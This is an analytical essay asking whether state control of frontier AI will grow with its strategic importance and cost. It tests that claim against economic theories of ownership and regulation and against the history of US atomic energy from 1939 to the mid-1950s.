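# Does state control of advanced AI grow as its importance and cost rise? Evidence from the history of nationalisation and public oversight of technology

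## What counts as state control of a technology, and what is the claim about AI?

State control of a technology is a government's power to decide how people develop, release or use it, whether or not the government owns it. Governments have controlled some technologies much more than others. The United States made atomic energy a government monopoly after the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb, and several countries' central governments ran the railways during the world wars. Yet governments let private firms and users take over most of the internet and of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. One common explanation is that states take control of whatever matters most to national power or costs too much for anyone else to build. If that is right, states should next take control of artificial intelligence (AI), because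 its importance and cost keep growing while private companies build the most capable systems.

### Who builds frontier AI, and who owns the builders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a very large program that a developer trains on text, images and other data, using thousands of specialised chips, instead of writing out its rules by hand. One such model can draft a contract, write software and search other people's software for security holes. The last ability interests armies and spies as much as companies, so frontier AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. It is plausibly also a strategic technology, one that affects a nation's security or power in ways that private buyers and sellers do not take into account.

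Companies build over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, and a small number of organisations increasingly dominate frontier development. Quartz reports that American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 30.

The leading Western builders of these models, known as frontier developers, all have private owners. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit foundation controls it and Microsoft holds 27%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google DeepMind belongs to Google. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares on the stock market in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company that goes public this way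 still has private owners, because investors, not the government, own its shares.

### Owning a company and controlling it

By July 2026 the US government had bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It owned no part of OpenAI, which was only in early talks about giving it a 5% stake. Yet the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake*, 2026). Anthropic had to hold back some of its Claude models until the government lifted export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. A 10% stake does not by itself let a shareholder decide what a company sells, and the government had more say over product releases at OpenAI and Anthropic, in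 which it owned no shares, than at Intel.

Statisticians also separate the two. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles the *Product Market Regulation Indicators* to measure how far government rules restrict competition. The indicators score public ownership in one component and controls on private firms, such as price regulation, in another. The ownership component also counts firms that a government controls indirectly through special voting rights. One example is a golden share, a small or nominal state holding that carries special powers, such as a veto over a sale. The indicators rest mostly on the law as written and hardly reflect how officials apply it. This is a weakness when measuring control of AI, because a request like the one OpenAI received would barely affect the scores.

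Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company or industry into government ownership, and it is only one way for a state to gain control. Soft nationalisation is the gradual growth of government control over companies that stay privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States is already on this path and treats outright seizure as the far end of a continuum. In its account, the important questions are who has custody of a model, who may use it and who can authorise its release.

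Neither kind of nationalisation guarantees public oversight, meaning scrutiny by bodies that answer to the public, such as legislatures, courts and independent regulators. An agency that classifies a research programme gains control over it, but also makes it harder for a legislature to find out what the programme does.

### A scale of control

Political scientists have long ranked the tools of government by how much state coercion each requires, as the Canadian scholar Bruce Doern and several colleagues did. One version of their ranking, in Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!*, runs from self-regulation through exhortation, expenditure and regulation to public ownership. Because that list has to cover everything from farm policy to tobacco, a more specific one is useful for technology, with the lightest forms of control at the top.

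| Form of control | What the state gains | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Knowledge of what the company is building and how its tests went | Every decision |
| Purchasing power | Influence through the conditions in its contracts | The right to turn the contract down |
| Export control | A say over foreign customers and foreign staff | Sales and use at home |
| Secrecy | The power to decide who may see, discuss or publish the work | Its property, and work among people with clearance |
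| Licensing | A veto in advance, since nobody may act without prior approval | The running of the business within the licence |
| Priority orders | First place in the queue for the company's output | Payment, and whatever capacity is left |
| Government shareholding | Votes, a share of profits and sometimes a golden share | Management, in most cases |
| Temporary operation | Command of the business for a limited time | Legal title |
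| Full ownership | The assets and the right to direct them | At most a contract to run them |
| Ban on private activity | A monopoly, with no new private entrants | Nothing |

The order is only rough. Government shareholding is well below export control in the table, but Washington's stake in Intel gave it no obvious say over product launches, while export controls on Anthropic stopped one. A government that buys most of an industry's output can set contract terms that no licensing office would dare to impose. Full ownership can also give the state less control than the term suggests. Under a government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, the state owns a plant or laboratory but pays a private firm to run it, and the firm's managers may make many of the decisions themselves.

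Doern's version had the same problem. Howlett and Ramesh (1993), in *Patterns of Policy Instrument Choice*, point out that coercion is hard to measure, since it is not obvious whether a tax is more or less coercive than a state-owned company. They suspect that Doern's ranking reflects how precisely each tool hits its target. The stages that The Cairo Review expects in the United States also differ from the table, which places secrecy and purchasing power before licensing. The forecast starts with visibility (reporting, testing, disclosure of large computing clusters), moves to conditional permission for some training runs and releases, and only then reaches "operational integration", which includes classified development and dependence on defence contracts.

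Even so, the ranking is good enough to identify large differences. A move from reporting duties to full ownership clearly increases state control, while a move from licensing to priority orders may not. In close cases, it helps to look at what happens when the company and the government disagree about building, releasing or using the technology. If the company can refuse and carry on, control is low, even if the law gives the government strong powers. Governments also use several forms of control at once, so a technology's position depends on both the strongest form in use and how many of the decisions about building, release and use the state can settle.

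### The claim, put so that it could be false

The claim is that as a technology's strategic importance or its cost rises, the state's control over it rises along this scale.

This differs from Doern's theory in what causes control to increase. Doern and colleagues held that governments prefer the gentlest tool available and "move up the scale" when the people they are trying to regulate resist. Howlett and Ramesh found that this gradual escalation fits the evidence poorly. Governments often use a coercive tool first to look tough, and from the early 1980s governments in almost every country moved down the scale by selling off state companies. The first observation is compatible with the claim about AI, which requires only that control end up higher where importance or cost has risen, whatever order the steps come in. The second is harder to reconcile with it. Waves of nationalisation in the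 1930s and 1940s, and of privatisation in the 1980s and 1990s, suggest that governments copy one another or follow the ideas of their time, since it would be odd if the importance of so many industries had risen and fallen on the same schedule.

If a technology counts as strategic because the government took it over, the claim that governments take over strategic technologies is true by definition and explains nothing. Howlett and Ramesh found a related fault in Doern's theory, which could attribute privatisation to either a strengthening or a weakening of the same political pressures. A fair test therefore needs a measure of importance that does not depend on the state's response, such as how far armed forces and intelligence agencies already relied on the technology, or how much damage a rival could do by getting ahead in it.

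The relevant cost is that of building the technology at the frontier, which might drive private firms out and leave the state as the only possible backer. The price of buying out the existing owners is separate, and a higher price may well make state control less likely. Anthropic's valuation of $1.75 trillion makes nationalisation with full compensation harder, whatever it costs to train the next model.

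Importance and cost have to be tested separately because they often rise together. The atomic bomb was decisive in war and enormously expensive, so its history cannot show which of the two led the government to take control. Frontier AI presents the same problem because its cost and importance are both rising. Stanford HAI found that the computing power behind notable models has grown by a factor of roughly 3.3 a year since 2022, which is about 36-fold over three years. Spending has grown more slowly because each unit of computing gets cheaper. In the same period, models became good enough at finding software flaws that, according to reports cited in The Cairo Review, the US National Security Agency was using one to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

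To separate the effects of importance and cost, we can look at technologies that are high in one and low in the other. Encryption matters greatly to spies but costs little to write, so if importance drives state control, we would expect governments to have kept tight control of it. A new medicine can cost a fortune to develop and have no bearing on national power, so if cost alone drives state control, we would expect governments to be taking over drug development.

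### The cases people remember

Most people asked for an example of how a government deals with a powerful technology would probably name the atomic bomb. They remember it partly because the state took over so completely, so it is a poor guide to how often states do this.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes described the general problem, called selection bias, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Researchers who study only cases in which something happened can learn what those cases have in common, but not whether the common feature caused the result, because cases in which it didn't happen may share that feature. Her example was the belief that repressing trade unions helps poor countries to grow. Scholars had drawn this belief largely from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while keeping labour under tight control.

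Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions, legal and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly under government control, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression seemed to matter, as differences in the score accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the wider set of developing countries the figure fell to 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Plenty of slow-growing countries had repressed their workers too. Geddes adds that such a simple comparison cannot prove the original idea wrong, since other factors might be hiding a real effect, but it does show that the famous cases had never supported the idea.

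The argument that AI will be nationalised links strategic importance to government takeover, and it has the same weakness as the argument linking repression to fast growth. The bomb was important and the state took it over, but we can learn little from this case until we know how many other important technologies the state left alone and how many unimportant industries it nationalised.

The East Asian countries were chosen for their region, not their growth rates, but growth in the region was unusually high, so the effect was much the same as choosing them for growth. A study of technology that draws its cases from wars or weapons programmes makes this mistake, because governments at war control more of everything. Geddes also objects to ending a case history at a point chosen for its outcome. A history of atomic energy that stops in the 1940s will look very different from one that continues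 to privately owned power stations. Sceptics can make the same mistake if they rely on famous cases of the state letting a technology go, such as the internet, because a list of such releases is no fairer a sample than a list of takeovers.

Geddes's remedy is to define all the cases a theory applies to, then study all of them or a random sample. No one has a complete list of strategic technologies, so any conclusion here will be less certain than one about countries. The best substitute is to include both takeovers and releases, follow each case past its most dramatic moment, and give weight to studies that count the industries in which nothing happened.

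### What would count against the claim

Continued private ownership would not by itself be evidence against the claim, since state control can increase a great deal without a change of owner. New employment, tax and consumer protection laws would not support it, because large industries attract such laws as they grow, and none of them lets a government decide what a firm may develop or release.

The strongest evidence against the claim would be technologies that became steadily more important to national security over decades while state control of them weakened. Because the claim describes a tendency, one or two such cases would not refute it, but it would fail if they were about as common as state takeovers.

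Timing could also undermine the claim. If control jumps at the outbreak of a war and drops back afterwards, although the technology matters as much as before, then the emergency explains the change better than importance does. Defenders of the claim might reply that government powers tend to stay larger after a crisis than they were before it (the ratchet effect), but that is a separate claim about crises and needs its own evidence. Similarly, if control of the same technology differs widely between countries with similar security worries, or swings with each change of governing party, then ideology and institutions explain more than importance does.

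The claim about cost would fail if governments controlled expensive technologies no more tightly than cheap ones of similar importance. It would also be doubtful if private investors kept funding a technology as its cost rose. They have done so for AI so far. Quartz puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025.

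## Why would strategic importance and cost lead a government to take control?

Importance alone gives a government little reason to take over an industry. Wheat is essential, yet most countries can easily buy it on an open market. A theory of state control has to identify a problem that arises when the state leaves private firms alone, and explain why fixing it requires control rather than just money or a contract.

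### What makes a technology strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, define a strategic asset as one with "important rivalrous externalities". An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people outside a decision, so the firm or military service making the decision gives it too little weight. It is rivalrous when it helps or hurts one nation relative to its competitors. They offer a rough formula:

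strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Ding and Dafoe's term "nationalization" is unfortunate because it refers to the degree of rivalry between nations, not to state ownership.

Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are essential to infantry platoons, but most countries can build or buy them easily. A brewing technique that takes years to master might keep competitors out, but beer hardly affects national power. ITER, a 35-nation fusion project, is important and very hard for anyone else to match, but its benefits will spread across countries.

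Ding and Dafoe add that even nuclear weapons may score low if states have already taken all the externalities into account. The score therefore measures what private firms and separate military services still get wrong, and it can fall after the government steps in.

The externalities come in three kinds, which Ding and Dafoe call strategic logics. Under the cumulative logic, early leaders are hard to catch because production takes huge investment or long experience. Aircraft engines have fit this pattern since 1945, and Chinese defence firms still trailed the top producers when Ding and Dafoe wrote, despite state support. A government that wants more investment than the market provides can offer subsidies or guaranteed orders while leaving the producer in private hands.

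The infrastructure logic applies to technologies that make many other activities more productive. Between 1850 and 1890, American railways helped workers to move, factories to grow and food to reach distant cities, but the railway companies could charge for only part of that benefit. Public funding and common standards are the obvious remedies, but state ownership guarantees neither. The German navy started work on radar in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force, although both belonged to the same state. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters went up to intercept them.

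The dependency logic applies to supplies that an enemy could cut off. In the First World War, a British naval blockade cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates. Germany needed nitrates for explosives and might have lost much earlier if it had not learned to make synthetic nitrogen. Stockpiles, substitutes and extra suppliers all reduce this danger. Sometimes a government has to rescue a domestic supplier. In 1988, the only producer of a rayon fibre used in American missiles and rockets announced that it was closing, and government and aerospace officials negotiated a deal to keep it open.

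When a good fits all three logics, as oil and microchips do, the remedies can conflict. American firms had about half of the world market for chip-making equipment. Export controls on this equipment exploit China's dependence, but they also reduce the sales that help those firms stay ahead of European and Japanese competitors.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that all three logics also apply to AI. They consider infrastructure the most important, because AI could raise productivity across the economy, and think dependency gets disproportionate attention. The cumulative logic has probably become more important since 2021, because training the best models has become much more expensive.

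The theory is about which assets leaders should pay attention to, so it does not forecast nationalisation. Ding and Dafoe warn against adopting an industrial policy just because an asset is labelled "strategic", since government failures may do more harm than market failures. Officials also apply the label badly. In the 1980s the US Department of Commerce reported a trade deficit in "high-tech" industries that included scales and cash registers.

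The three logics also leave out a large part of the worry about AI. They deal mostly with underinvestment and insecure supply, but a model could also help someone attack a power grid, and its developer might never have to pay for the damage. Subsidies would make that problem worse. It calls for restrictive controls such as licensing, secrecy and export controls, so two people can agree that AI is strategic but disagree about whether the state should subsidise or restrict it.

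### When a contract is not enough

Governments buy weapons from private companies but would not hire a company to run the foreign ministry. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) attributes this difference to how much of the work a contract can cover.

No contract covers every circumstance. Whoever owns the asset, such as a prison or a computing centre, decides whatever the contract leaves open, a power economists call residual control rights. If contracts could cover everything, it would not matter whether the state or a company owned the asset, because either would have to follow the contract.

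In the model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Cutting costs also damages quality, in ways that the contract is too vague to forbid. A private owner can make the cut without permission, keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage. The owner has to bargain with the government to earn anything from an improvement, and is assumed to get half the gain. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, so the manager and the government take the damage into account when they bargain over a cut. But the government can replace a public manager and still use many of that manager's ideas, which weakens the manager's incentive to come up with them.

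Effort on cutting costs, *e*, saves c(e) and does damage b(e). Effort on quality, *i*, brings a net gain of β(i). A prime mark (′) means the extra result from one more unit of effort, and each unit costs the manager 1.

| | Effort on cutting costs stops when | Effort on quality stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
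| Public manager | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

A private owner cuts costs too much because the owner does not take the resulting damage into account. A public manager cuts them too little. The public manager also works less on quality than a private owner would, unless λ is 1, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the public manager is harder to replace.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars. A laboratory trains an AI model for the government. Its manager could run fewer safety checks, which would save 100 and take effort worth 60. The manager could also make the model harder to steal, which would be worth 60 to the government and take effort worth 20. A private owner would get all of the savings and half the value of the added security, 100 and 30, so it makes both changes. A public manager who gets only a tenth of any gain makes neither,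 because that share is worth less than the effort, so under public ownership the government gets only the basic service.

If running fewer checks does damage of 10, private ownership adds 100 − 60 − 10 + 60 − 20 = 70, compared with zero under public ownership. If the damage is 90, the owner behaves in the same way, but private ownership adds −10, so public ownership is better.

| Damage from fewer checks | Value of the improvement | Public manager's share | Private ownership adds | Public ownership adds |
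|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | A tenth | 70 | 0 |
| 90 | 60 | A tenth | −10 | 0 |
| 90 | 150 | A tenth | 80 | 0 |
| 90 | 150 | Half | 80 | 130 |

Dangerous cost-cutting does not by itself make public ownership better, as the last two rows show. When the possible improvement is more valuable, private ownership is better again, unless the public manager also has a strong enough incentive to make the improvement. More generally, public ownership is better when the damage from cost-cutting nearly cancels the savings and either improvements matter little or public staff have almost as much incentive to make them as a private owner.

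The model assumes that damage never exceeds the saving, while people who fear an AI catastrophe worry about damage many times larger. It also starts by assuming that the government is public-spirited. Hart and colleagues say that corruption would lead politicians to privatise too much, and that patronage, such as giving public jobs to supporters, would lead them to privatise too little.

Studies of outsourcing broadly support the theory. In *Outsourcing Public Services*, Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson (2019) found rather good results for services without severe contracting problems. Results were mixed where contracts were harder to write, but most of the evidence favoured public provision. Hart and colleagues give the example of a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey, whose contract let the operator hire former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran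 away and called the police.

Hart and colleagues argue that weapons are a good case for private supply because the government can write performance requirements into the contract and badly needs innovation. The armed forces are riskier to leave to a company. A private owner of the nuclear arsenal could refuse to use it in an emergency until the government paid a huge sum, which economists call a hold-up. A general could try the same, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private owner, and that might be too late.

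Frontier AI resembles both. Buyers can test much of what a model does, and improvements are valuable, which favours private supply. But nobody can list in advance every use an army will want or every danger a new model will bring. The Cairo Review describes a confrontation in early 2026 between the US Department of War and Anthropic over military use of AI. Under the theory, we would expect such disputes when a supplier keeps the right to decide what the contract leaves open.

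In this model, greater importance raises both the damage from cutting corners and the value of improvements. It therefore strengthens the case for government ownership only if the damage grows faster than the value of improvements, or if the government cannot risk waiting for a breach.

Competition can help if customers notice poor quality and switch to another supplier. It works badly when the harm falls on people who are not customers, and regulation is the usual answer. Hart and colleagues point out that regulation is also an incomplete contract, so a licence will have gaps. But a regulator that could inspect a laboratory and halt its work on suspicion would have much of the power that the government has over the general, without the government buying the company.

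### When one supplier is cheaper than several

Cost gives governments a different reason to intervene. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, defines a natural monopoly as a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. If C is the cost of production and *k* firms would otherwise share a total output of Q, the condition is

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

In the simplest case, a firm pays a fixed cost *F* and then a constant cost *c* for each unit, so its average cost, *F*/*q* + *c*, falls as its output, *q*, grows. If training a model costs $1 billion (another invented number) and answering a question costs every developer the same, two developers with equally good models will spend $1 billion more than one would to serve the same customers.

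A single supplier can overcharge, however, and American antitrust law does not forbid monopoly as such. Joskow describes several remedies. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed that firms bid for the right to be the monopolist, with the contract going to the firm that offers the lowest price. Oliver Williamson objected that such contracts break down when the investment is long-lived and conditions change, because one side will exploit gaps in the terms. Most American states and the federal government have preferred independent commissions, which set prices and terms of service for private companies. The last remedy is public ownership.

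Public bodies account for only about 20% of American electricity and almost none of American telephone or gas networks. In much of Europe, Latin America and Asia, state companies dominated these industries until around the end of the twentieth century. The technology and its costs were much the same everywhere, so natural monopoly may explain why governments intervened but cannot explain why some chose ownership. Moszoro (2018), in *Public-Private Monopoly*, finds that a private monopoly charges too much, a public one has higher costs because it lacks know-how, and regulation is expensive because the regulator knows less than the firm.

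Until the 1930s, American courts let governments set a private company's prices only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when the product was a necessity and its supplier had a natural monopoly. That rule is quite close to the claim that importance and cost lead to state control, but it justified control over prices and service, not ownership.

Economists disagree about whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points to high training costs, low usage costs and scarce talent, data and computing power, and suggests that governments might have to regulate the leading developers like public utilities. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, still see a tendency towards concentration but describe competition among the leading developers as fierce. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports falling prices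 and improving performance, but also significant risks to competition elsewhere in the industry. The law review article *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) rejects the idea altogether and warns that intervening could raise prices and reduce quality in the long run.

The sceptics have the stronger case for now, since a market with falling prices and several strong competitors does not look like a monopoly. If one developer did pull far ahead, the monopoly argument would support controls on prices and access. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* also proposes public options, which are services that the state offers alongside private ones. These measures would make AI cheaper or fairer but do little to settle whether a dangerous model should go on sale.

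### Projects too large or too risky for private investors

A state can also be the only one willing to pay for an expensive project. High cost alone is a weak reason for this, because investors can pool their money and will fund almost anything they expect to be profitable enough. Ding and Dafoe use a stronger reason, that the payoff may take too long to arrive or may go mostly to other people. They cite Vernon Ruttan's study of six technologies with uses across the whole economy, which found that large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up their commercial development.

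Ding and Dafoe expected AI investors to have the same difficulty capturing the gains, but this has not deterred investors so far. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies own a growing share of AI supercomputers and that the public share has shrunk, probably because the machines' economic importance has attracted private investment. Here importance seems to have shifted ownership away from the state, contrary to the claim that it increases state control.

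A government might take over AI developers if their private funding ran out. *Sovereign by necessity* calls the leading developers commercially fragile because they depend on the market's continued confidence, although it says another company would probably buy one that failed. The essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that, if investors withdraw, the government should run the companies' research like national laboratories and their computing like a water or electricity utility. High costs make a loss of investors more likely but do not guarantee it, and a cheap project with no prospect of profit would need public money just as much.

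A government can also support a company without owning it, through grants, loan guarantees or promises to buy the product. It then gains only as much control as the conditions of that support allow. Even a rescue meant to be temporary may leave the state with lasting powers if the ratchet effect holds.

Full ownership appeals most to a government that has several of these problems at once, because it gives the government control over prices, supply, secrecy and release. But it also brings the weak incentives in Hart and colleagues' model and the lack of know-how in Moszoro's. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke think the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. They find it plausible that the government will have a strong say over uses such as cyber operations and weapons development, less control over commercial products, and little or no ownership of the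 companies.

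## How did atomic energy become a government monopoly, and how long did the monopoly last?

Atomic energy is the strongest case for the claim that states take control of whatever matters most. In the United States, it went from research in a few university laboratories in 1939 to a legal government monopoly in 1946, but the full monopoly lasted only eight years. Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964, but it has kept weapons in government hands throughout.

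### University physics and the first $6,000

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits in two and releases energy. Each split also releases neutrons, particles that can split more nuclei, so physicists soon saw that a chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) reports that for the next two years, university scientists did most of the American research and private foundations paid for most of it.

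The US government heard about the military possibilities almost at once and did very little. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the official account published days after Hiroshima, describes a telephone call from Columbia University to the Navy Department in March 1939. The physicist Enrico Fermi then met Navy representatives, who expressed interest and asked to be told of any progress. That autumn a letter from Albert Einstein helped persuade President Roosevelt to appoint a committee on uranium. The Army and Navy gave the committee its first money, $6,000 for materials, in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

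For more than two years, the state had almost no control over a potentially decisive technology. Few people believed that a bomb would be ready in time to matter. Even Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. If a technology's importance drives state control, it does so only once officials believe the technology is important.

### Secrecy without the state

Some physicists tried to restrict knowledge of atomic energy before the government did. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, organised a pact in early 1939. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery, but would ask the editors not to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

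The leading British and American groups agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Its members doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and feared losing credit and funding for their work if someone broke it. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments.

A second attempt at secrecy succeeded in 1940. Szilard had asked the government's uranium committee to organise it, and an admiral replied that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished. The physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded journal editors to send him any papers they were unsure about publishing, and his committee decided which ones to hold back. By then France was falling to the German army, and colleagues who would have objected six months earlier agreed to the arrangement.

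The secrecy may have affected the war. Earlier that spring Fermi had reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and is therefore suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of.

The histories disagree about how voluntary this was. Weart finds no government involvement and Smyth calls it purely voluntary, but Gosling credits Vannevar Bush, the head of a new federal research committee, with blocking publication. The truth is probably in between, since Lyman Briggs, the official who chaired the uranium committee, also sat on Breit's panel, but no law obliged editors to follow the panel's advice.

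### The Army takes over

In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it might be ready in about two years. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. An American review that November, a month before the United States entered the war, estimated that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million.

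In mid-1942 Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over engineering design, site selection and the purchase of materials. The Corps had the construction experience, and military control would make the work easier to keep secret. Research scientists had run the programme until then, and Gosling writes that they now played a supporting role. General Leslie Groves took command in September. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion, roughly 1% of US output in 1945, and at its peak it employed about 130,000 people.

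Gosling argues that no single decision created the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt's approval of $500 million in December 1942 followed from commitments he had made that January, and those followed from tentative ones in 1939. State control arrived in steps even in this best-known case, although the largest steps took only about a year in total.

### Private companies in government plants

The Army could not run chemical factories on this scale, so Groves hired companies that could. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide each ran a plant that separated uranium-235. DuPont, a maker of explosives and chemicals, built and ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The reactors produced plutonium, an artificial element that also works in a bomb.

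DuPont was reluctant to take part. Its engineers thought regular plutonium production by 1945 was unlikely, and the Nuclear Museum reports that it took a call from Roosevelt to win over the company's president. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, critics had called the firm a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its managers feared the same criticism again. They therefore accepted a fee of one dollar, gave the government all patent rights and said the company would leave the atomic business when the war ended. In return, the government paid all costs and protected the company against losses.

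These plants were government-owned and contractor-operated. The government set the mission and owned everything, including the equipment, and the contractor supplied the managers and staff. The University of California ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos under the same arrangement, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*.

Ownership gave the government control of the plants but not of the people who knew how to run them. DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it turned down a plea from the Secretary of War to stay. By 1950 the government had a legal monopoly of atomic energy, but when it wanted new reactors it still depended on DuPont, which was free to refuse. The company agreed to consider the job only if it had full responsibility for design, construction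 and early operation. It also wanted a letter from President Truman confirming that the project was vital to national security. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the fee was another dollar.

Before the Manhattan Project, the government had used such contractors only in national emergencies, as Buck points out in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983). It kept them on after the war, and contractors still operate sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen laboratories. They have run the three nuclear weapons laboratories since those were founded, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013).

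The government built the atomic industry with public money and nationalised very little, because there was no private atomic industry to take over in 1942. Frontier AI developers already have products, customers and shareholders, so a government that wanted a similar monopoly in AI would have to buy or seize existing businesses.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control the plants. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945 proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence. Anyone who broke its security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Groves and Bush supported the bill, but many of the project's scientists objected that it would prolong military control of their research, which they had tolerated only because of the war.

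Their lobbying slowed the bill, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that called for five full-time civilian commissioners and civilian custody of the weapons. Groves opposed it, but McMahon's bill passed both houses, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The dispute was only over which part of the state would be in charge. Both bills kept the government dominant, and nobody with much influence proposed leaving the field to private companies.

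The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. The term covered plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material that the Commission found capable of releasing large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. Existing owners would receive compensation.

The Commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that produced such material. An ordinary uranium reactor makes some plutonium as it runs, so this rule stopped power companies from owning reactors. Research facilities were exempt if they could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private prospectors could still look for and mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell the ore.

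The Act barred new patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material. It also revoked existing ones and compensated their owners. Anyone who invented something useful for either purpose had to send the Commission a full description, usually within sixty days, unless a patent application already described it.

The rules on information went further. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. This data was secret from the moment it existed, whereas other documents normally became secret only when an official classified them. The definition was wide enough to include calculations that a private citizen had made alone. Passing on restricted data with intent to harm the United States could bring the death penalty.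 The Act also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. This shut out Britain, whose scientists had worked at every Manhattan Project site.

Even so, Congress expected the monopoly to change. It wrote in the Act's opening section that the law would need revision, and it listed "free competition in private enterprise" among the Act's aims. Once a civilian use became practical, the Commission had to report on it to the President, who would send the report to Congress. The Commission could issue licences after Congress had been in session for a further ninety days, though not for most activities that produced fissionable material.

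### How the monopoly loosened

Eight years later Congress opened reactors to private owners, mostly for strategic reasons. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, find that the United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity in the early 1950s, but officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop it first. In 1953 Commissioner Thomas Murray warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won this "nuclear power race".

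This fits poorly with the claim that control rises with importance. As officials came to see civilian nuclear power as more important to their rivalry with the Soviet Union, they invited companies in because they thought industry would develop it faster. It also helped that by 1954, Buck writes, the country had enough uranium for its military needs.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and gave them much better access to technical information. A company first needed a construction permit, which the Commission could grant before every safety question had an answer. Once the plant was complete and met the safety requirements, the company received a licence to load fuel and start operating. The text of the Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954), also has sections on hearings, court review and the revocation of licences.

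Companies were slow to build nuclear plants because they would cost far more than coal plants, quick profits were unlikely, and an accident could ruin the owner. The Commission therefore offered free research in its own laboratories, subsidies for companies' own research, and free use of government fuel for seven years. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build plants, two of them without government help.

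Some members of Congress thought this was too slow. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself, but their bill lost narrowly. High cost created pressure for public ownership, but Congress stayed with subsidies.

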